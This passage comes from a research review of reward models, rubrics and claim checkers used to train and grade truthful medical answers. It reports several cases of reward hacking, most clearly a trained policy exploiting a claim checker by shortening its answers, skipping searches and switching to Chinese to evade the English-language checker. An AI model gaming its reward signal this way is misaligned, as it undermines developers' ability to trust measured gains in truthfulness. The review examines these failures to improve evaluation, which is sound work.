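| Preference only | 53 of 94 | 76 of 100 | 91.8% |
| Correctness only | 50 of 94 | 84 of 100 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 of 94 | 86 of 100 | 94.9% |

On CRUD, the correctness reward on its own produced many more fully correct answers, but the average share of correct sentences fell slightly. This could happen if the answers became shorter, because one false sentence makes up more of a short answer. Adding a preference reward gave the best results on every measure in the table. Correctness labels may work better alongside preference labels than as a replacement for them, but this is one experiment outside medicine, with a language model as the judge.

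### Other signals in truth labels

A reward model trained on correctness labels can learn to reward something else, such as answer length. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with legal questions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. Language models labelled the answers for support, correctness and completeness, and the best answer was to decline when the supplied documents were insufficient. Answers that decline are usually short, so many of the labels could be predicted from length. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

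Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 59.3% on the legal pairs before this training and 66.0% after training on legal and general pairs. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and bad answers to match the length of good ones, the score rose to 84.9%. Most of the published percentages don't fit the paper's listed 156 test pairs, so the test pairs may have been rewritten too. If so, part of the gain could come from the model recognising the style of the rewrites. No lawyers checked the labels.

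In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that three off-the-shelf reward models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. Fulay told Communications of the ACM that the team wondered whether human preference labels were the cause. To find out, the researchers trained new reward models on true and false statements instead.

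One study trained language models of three sizes on each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap was usually larger for larger models. The direction varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on labour unions and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty.

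Fulay and colleagues searched the truth datasets for political material and found that it made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the others. They removed what they found before training. One of the few items with a possible lean was a science question whose correct answer is that human actions caused recent global warming. However, keyword searches can miss subtler content, and the researchers acknowledge that their idea of what counts as political is Western and especially American.

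Wording is another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more negations, for example, a reward model could connect the two. The researchers tested this with a simple model that sees only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, so wording may explain the result for that dataset, but it didn't reproduce the pattern on the other three. The machine-written set also had some bad labels. The researchers inspected several hundred of its statements and found that only 90–95% were objectively true or false.

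The political test pairs are also questionable. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and the two statements in a pair can make different factual claims. One pair contrasts the claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs with the claim that subsidies distort the market. A reward model may score one of these higher because of the evidence for it rather than its politics.

The study's biggest gap is the lack of a control. The underlying language models may already have leaned left after pre-training, and almost any reward training might have revealed this. Training the same models on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled would help show whether the truth labels caused the lean. The 12 combinations also share one family of language models and one set of political statements, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent results.

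Even so, these reward models were trained on labels about truth, and their scores still differed systematically on something else. A medical dataset could have the same effect if, for instance, most of its false answers recommend a drug and most of its true ones advise caution. A reward model trained on it might then give too low a score to the correct advice to take methotrexate once a week. Developers can check for this by scoring pairs of true answers in which only one recommends treatment.

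## Rubrics and fact checks as rewards

A scalar reward model scores an answer without looking anything up. Developers can instead give a grader a list of facts to look for, or check each claim in an answer against medical sources. Either method produces a score that can replace the preference score or be added to it.

### How rubric grading works

A rubric is a list of criteria, each usually worth some number of points. A language model checks the answer against each criterion in turn. For the methotrexate question, a doctor might write a rubric that gives 10 points for saying that the tablets are taken weekly, 5 for mentioning blood tests and 5 for listing the warning signs, and takes away 10 for telling the patient to take them more often.

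HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of about 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics like this and divides the points an answer earns by the total positive points available. The weekly answer would get 20 out of 20. The daily answer, if otherwise identical, would get 10 points for the blood tests and warning signs and lose 10 for the schedule, so it would score 0. But a rubric penalises a falsehood only if one of its criteria covers it, so if the doctor had listed only the blood tests and warning signs, both answers would get full marks.

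### Three kinds of rubric on MedHallu

Farrow and colleagues tested three kinds of rubric on the 490 MedHallu pairs whose true answers make sense without the original study. The generic rubric has the same 12 criteria for every question, including one for medical accuracy. The other two kinds come from published systems. OpenRubrics generates about eight general criteria for each question. RubricHub generates about 29 that include specific facts, and the researchers let it use the body of the original study's abstract.

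Three language models graded every answer with each kind of rubric. The table shows the paired AUROC on the 195 hard pairs, with the figure for all 490 pairs in brackets. Chance is 0.5:

| Grader | Generic rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.397 (0.583) | 0.513 (0.626) | 0.736 (0.785) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.500 (0.649) | 0.582 (0.658) | 0.767 (0.817) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 (0.794) | 0.580 (0.669) | 0.792 (0.826) |

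With the generic rubric, Qwen3-14B did worse than chance on the hard pairs (95% interval 0.341–0.456). It scored the false answer higher in 46.7% of them and the true answer higher in 26.2%. MedHallu's definition of "hard" may explain part of this, since an older Qwen model had already misjudged every hard pair.

The RubricHub results support Farrow and colleagues' conclusion that more specific rubrics better separate true answers from false ones, but GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic rubric. Criteria written for a particular question seem to help a capable grader only if they name the facts to check.

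Much of RubricHub's advantage also comes from the abstract. A small model that only measured how well the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well on the hard pairs. Developers rarely have a document that answers the user's question so directly.

To find out which criteria mattered, the researchers had a language model sort RubricHub's criteria for the hard pairs. It classed 79% as fact-checking, meaning someone could settle them by looking something up. Without those criteria, GPT-4.1's paired AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662.

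Most of this drop came from ties, which rose from 3.6% to 39.0% of pairs. The share of pairs in which the false answer scored higher fell from 19.0% to 14.4%. When the remaining criteria gave two answers different scores, the true one scored higher about 76% of the time, compared with 80% for the full rubric. Removing four-fifths of any rubric would probably produce more ties, so a useful control would be to remove the same number of criteria at random.

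### Planted errors in longer answers

Doctors who write rubrics for a benchmark can't know in advance what mistakes an answer will contain. Farrow and colleagues therefore took the o3 answers in which they had planted single errors, and graded the original and altered versions with each benchmark's own rubrics. They used 500 HealthBench questions, the 525 doctor-written tasks of HealthBench Professional, and a sample of online clinical cases from LiveMedBench:

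| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A system that chose between the two versions of a HealthBench answer by rubric score, breaking ties at random, would pick the original only about 60% of the time.

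HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question and HealthBench about eleven, which probably explains some of the difference in ties. But HealthBench questions with more criteria had only fewer ties, not higher paired AUROC, because many of the extra criteria had nothing to do with the planted error. By majority vote of three language models, only 8.1% of question-specific criteria referred to the altered content.

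The rubrics did best on errors that a doctor can anticipate. When the altered HealthBench answer told someone with urgent symptoms to wait, the paired AUROC was 0.846. It was 0.541 for wrong doses, which include wrong schedules, and 0.518 for wrong numerical thresholds, neither clearly above chance. Yet the clinical reviewers had unanimously rated these errors as able to affect patients' care. Changing weekly methotrexate to daily, for example, would count as a wrong dose, and in that group the rubric score stayed the same in 68.5% of pairs.

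Grading is also noisy. When GPT-4.1 regraded the HealthBench answers on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs, for example from a tie to a win for the original, so some of the wins for altered answers are probably noise. A newer grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than GPT-4.1 on another set of wrong doses (0.630 compared with 0.555), but its most common result was still a tie.

### False alarms from the remedies

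One remedy is to add criteria that describe kinds of error, such as fabricated evidence. On part of HealthBench, a grader using these criteria caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of unnecessarily urgent advice and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But it also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. A policy trained on this reward could learn to avoid citing the newest evidence.

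Farrow and colleagues also tried checking claims by web search, on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied on the rubrics. A language model split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each and judged whether the results supported it. The extracted claims included the planted error in 88.7% of pairs. The model found no support for 87.5% of these errors, so it caught about 78% of all the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked those flags, so some may have identified real mistakes by o3.

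The harm these flags do depends on how a developer uses them. The two answers in a pair share almost all their text, so flags on the shared claims should mostly cancel out when the answers are compared. If they cancelled completely, the original would have fewer flags in 78% of pairs and the same number in the rest, for a paired AUROC of about 0.89. Two answers written separately make different claims, so false alarms could easily decide which one ranks higher. A system that withheld every flagged answer would withhold more than half of the originals.

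### Splitting an answer into claims

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) adapted this kind of claim checking to medical answers. Developers had mostly tested earlier methods on biographies, whose sentences usually make sense on their own. Medical answers are harder to split into separate claims because they contain instructions, conditions and reassurance, such as "I spoke with your doctor", which no reference work can confirm.

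MedScore first has a language model rewrite each sentence as claims that can be checked separately, using the surrounding text to fill in what "it" or "this condition" refers to. Another language model then marks each claim true or false, using its own knowledge, a doctor's original answer to the question, or the five most relevant passages from a collection of medical papers, textbooks and Wikipedia articles. The final score is the share of claims marked true.

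Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. One answer told a patient that if some tests were rare, the doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore, an older method, split this into the claims that the tests are rare and that the doctors may recommend a specialist. The answer never asserted the first claim, and the second has lost its condition. Similarly, "if you have rheumatoid arthritis, take methotrexate once a week" could become "take methotrexate once a week", which isn't true for every cancer patient taking the drug. Huang and colleagues wrote their instructions to prevent this, and report extracting up to three times as many valid claims as existing methods.

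Another problem is that MedScore counts an unsupported claim the same as one that the evidence contradicts. One answer included the claim that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off physically demanding work after removing a ganglion, a type of cyst, from the wrist. The checker marked this false because the passages it had found contained no such recommendation, though the claim might well be true.

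Claim checkers can also miss errors and omissions. If the step that splits an answer into claims skips the sentence with the dose, the dose is never checked. If an answer never mentions the warning signs of methotrexate poisoning, there is no claim to mark false. That omission can make the answer unsafe even though it doesn't make it untruthful.

The final averaging step can rank a dangerous answer above a correct one even when the checker catches the error. Suppose the daily methotrexate answer makes ten claims and the checker correctly rejects only the schedule, for a score of 0.9. The weekly answer makes eight true claims, but the checker finds no evidence for one of them, so it scores 0.875. A developer could avoid this by giving more weight to claims about doses or to contradicted claims.

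### Training a policy with a claim checker

When a developer trains a policy on a checker's verdicts, any weakness in the checker can change how the policy writes. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical texts and answer questions, and compared four checkers. Each checker judged whether the retrieved passages supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The reward was

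reward = b × (1 + c) − format penalty

where b is between 0 and 1 and mostly measures how closely the answer's wording matches a reference answer. The number c is the average verdict on the claims, with +1 for supported, 0 for neither and −1.5 for contradicted, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. The format penalty applies to very short answers and to ones without the required markers.

The researchers measured answer quality with BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. The original model scored 0.538 before training:

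| Checker used in training | Claims labelled supported | BERTScore after training |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-3-8B, using word probabilities | 0% | 0.599 |
| PubMedBERT classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o mini to split, Meditron-3-8B to judge | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o mini for both | 86.1% | 0.591 |

The first checker labelled over 97% of claims as neither supported nor contradicted, so c was close to zero for almost every answer and had practically no effect on training. One cause was that the system cut off the retrieved passages after 256 tokens. Extending them to 768 tokens raised the share of supported claims from 0% to 35.7%.

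GPT-4o mini gave more varied verdicts, but the policy learned to exploit them by writing shorter answers. Because c is an average, one fully supported claim scores as high as ten, and each additional claim could lower the score. Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters. A penalty for very short answers raised it to 216, but the policy then wrote 98% of its answers without searching. A bonus for searching fixed that, but average length fell again, to 141 characters. In a later version with limits on searching and checking, the policy began answering in Chinese, which the English-language checker handled badly. This stopped when the researchers told it to answer in English.

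Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal produces better answers than a strong one, but the evidence for this is weak. The PubMedBERT classifier beat GPT-4o mini by only 0.009, with one training run each, and the checker that gave no useful signal did just as well as the classifier. BERTScore is also a poor measure of truth, since it would rate an answer saying "once a day" as almost identical to one saying "once a week". The study provides much better evidence that policies can exploit a claim checker.

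The share of supported claims isn't a reliable measure of truth either. For the policy trained with the first checker, the share was 0% by that checker's verdicts and 80.1% by GPT-4o mini's. Even a perfect checker of this kind measures whether the retrieved passages support the claims, and those passages may be wrong.

A claim checker can reward something other than truth, as did the rewards in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that credited length, format or brevity. Developers therefore need to compare the length and format of answers before and after training, and have someone check the facts independently of the reward.

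### Combining a rubric with fact checks

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model trained with both a rubric and a claim checker. Its predecessor, trained mainly on rubrics, met the common criteria and then began adding rarer clinical details that could earn further points. These additions increased the risk of false claims.

For the new model, a small language model splits each answer into claims, and a search system labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The splitter found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers, so the reward probably misses many claims. To save time, the system reuses earlier verdicts on claims with the same or a similar meaning, which cuts outside searches by about 85%. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse can confuse claims that differ slightly in dose. Their solution includes grouping similar claims,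 but it's hard to see how that would separate "once a week" from "once a day".

The total reward is the rubric score minus λ times the share of refuted or uncertain claims, with more weight on claims closer in meaning to the answer's sentences. λ rises with the rubric score, from almost 0 at a score of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and almost 1 at 0.95, so the policy learns to give complete answers before the full penalty for false claims applies. A fixed penalty reduced false claims about as much as this variable one but severely lowered the HealthBench score.

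As a side effect, this design can lead training to favour an answer that did worse on the rubric. Suppose a fifth of the claims in each of two answers fail the check. An answer with a rubric score of 0.80 has a λ of about 0.08 and a total reward of 0.785, while one with a rubric score of 0.90 has a λ of about 0.92 and a total reward of 0.715. If 8% of the claims failed, which is close to the model's rate without the fact penalty, the answer with the higher rubric score would get the higher reward (0.83 against 0.79).

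Adding the fact penalty reduced refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. That looks like a good tradeoff, but the evaluation used a more careful version of the same checker that supplied the reward. If the policy learned to write falsehoods that this kind of checker misses, the evaluation could have missed them too.

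These rates are per claim, and a single false claim makes an answer untruthful. In a test of the splitter, the average answer contained about 47 claims. If errors were independent, the share of 47-claim answers with no refuted claim would rise from about 11% to 31%. Errors tend to cluster, so both shares are probably higher, but many answers would still contain a false claim.

### Rewards for evidence and for abstaining

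A reward that depends only on the final answer does not train a policy to support that answer with real evidence. In *MedAgent-R1*, fabrication rose from 16.5% to 31.8% under answer-only rewards and fell to 4.7% when the reward included an evidence condition. However, the quality of the evidence limits how well such a reward can work.

*TruthRL* (2025), a training method for general questions, changes the incentive to guess with a scoring rule like the one in *Honesty over Accuracy*, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of guessing a drug's dose correctly. If correct answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.2 and "I don't know" scores 0, so training encourages guessing. With TruthRL's rewards, guessing averages −0.6 and abstaining still scores 0, so training encourages abstaining. The method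 still needs reference facts or a reliable checker to determine which answers are correct.

### Comparison with scalar reward models

| Method | Work per answer | Facts it needs | Errors it tends to miss | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One pass through a model | None beyond what it learned in training | Falsehoods it hasn't learned to recognise, or whose style it favours | True answers with hedges or an unfavoured style |
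| Rubric | A judgement on each criterion | Facts written into the criteria | Falsehoods that no criterion covers | Real studies flagged as fabricated |
| Claim check | Splitting, then a search and a verdict for each claim | Sources that cover the claims | Omissions and claims the splitter skips | True claims for which it finds no evidence |

Scoring costs add up quickly in training. Farrow and colleagues spent $60 grading roughly 3,200 LiveMedBench answers, or about 2 cents each. At that price, scoring 100,000 answers during training would cost about $2,000. They did not use MedScore in their search test because of the cost of computing and verifying its claims. Reusing verdicts makes claim checks cheaper but risks confusing similar doses.

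The accuracy of the three methods is harder to compare because they weren't tested on the same medical pairs. A scalar reward model might do better or worse than the 0.599 that rubrics achieved on HealthBench. It would rarely give the two versions of an answer the same score, but the true version wouldn't necessarily score higher.

To select an answer, a developer could use a scalar reward model to shortlist a few of many candidates, then check the claims only in those. For example, if 31 of 32 candidates recommend taking methotrexate weekly and one recommends taking it daily, a shortlist of four will include three weekly answers even if the reward model ranks the daily one first. The claim checker then has to catch the one wrong schedule, but it checks only four answers instead of 32.
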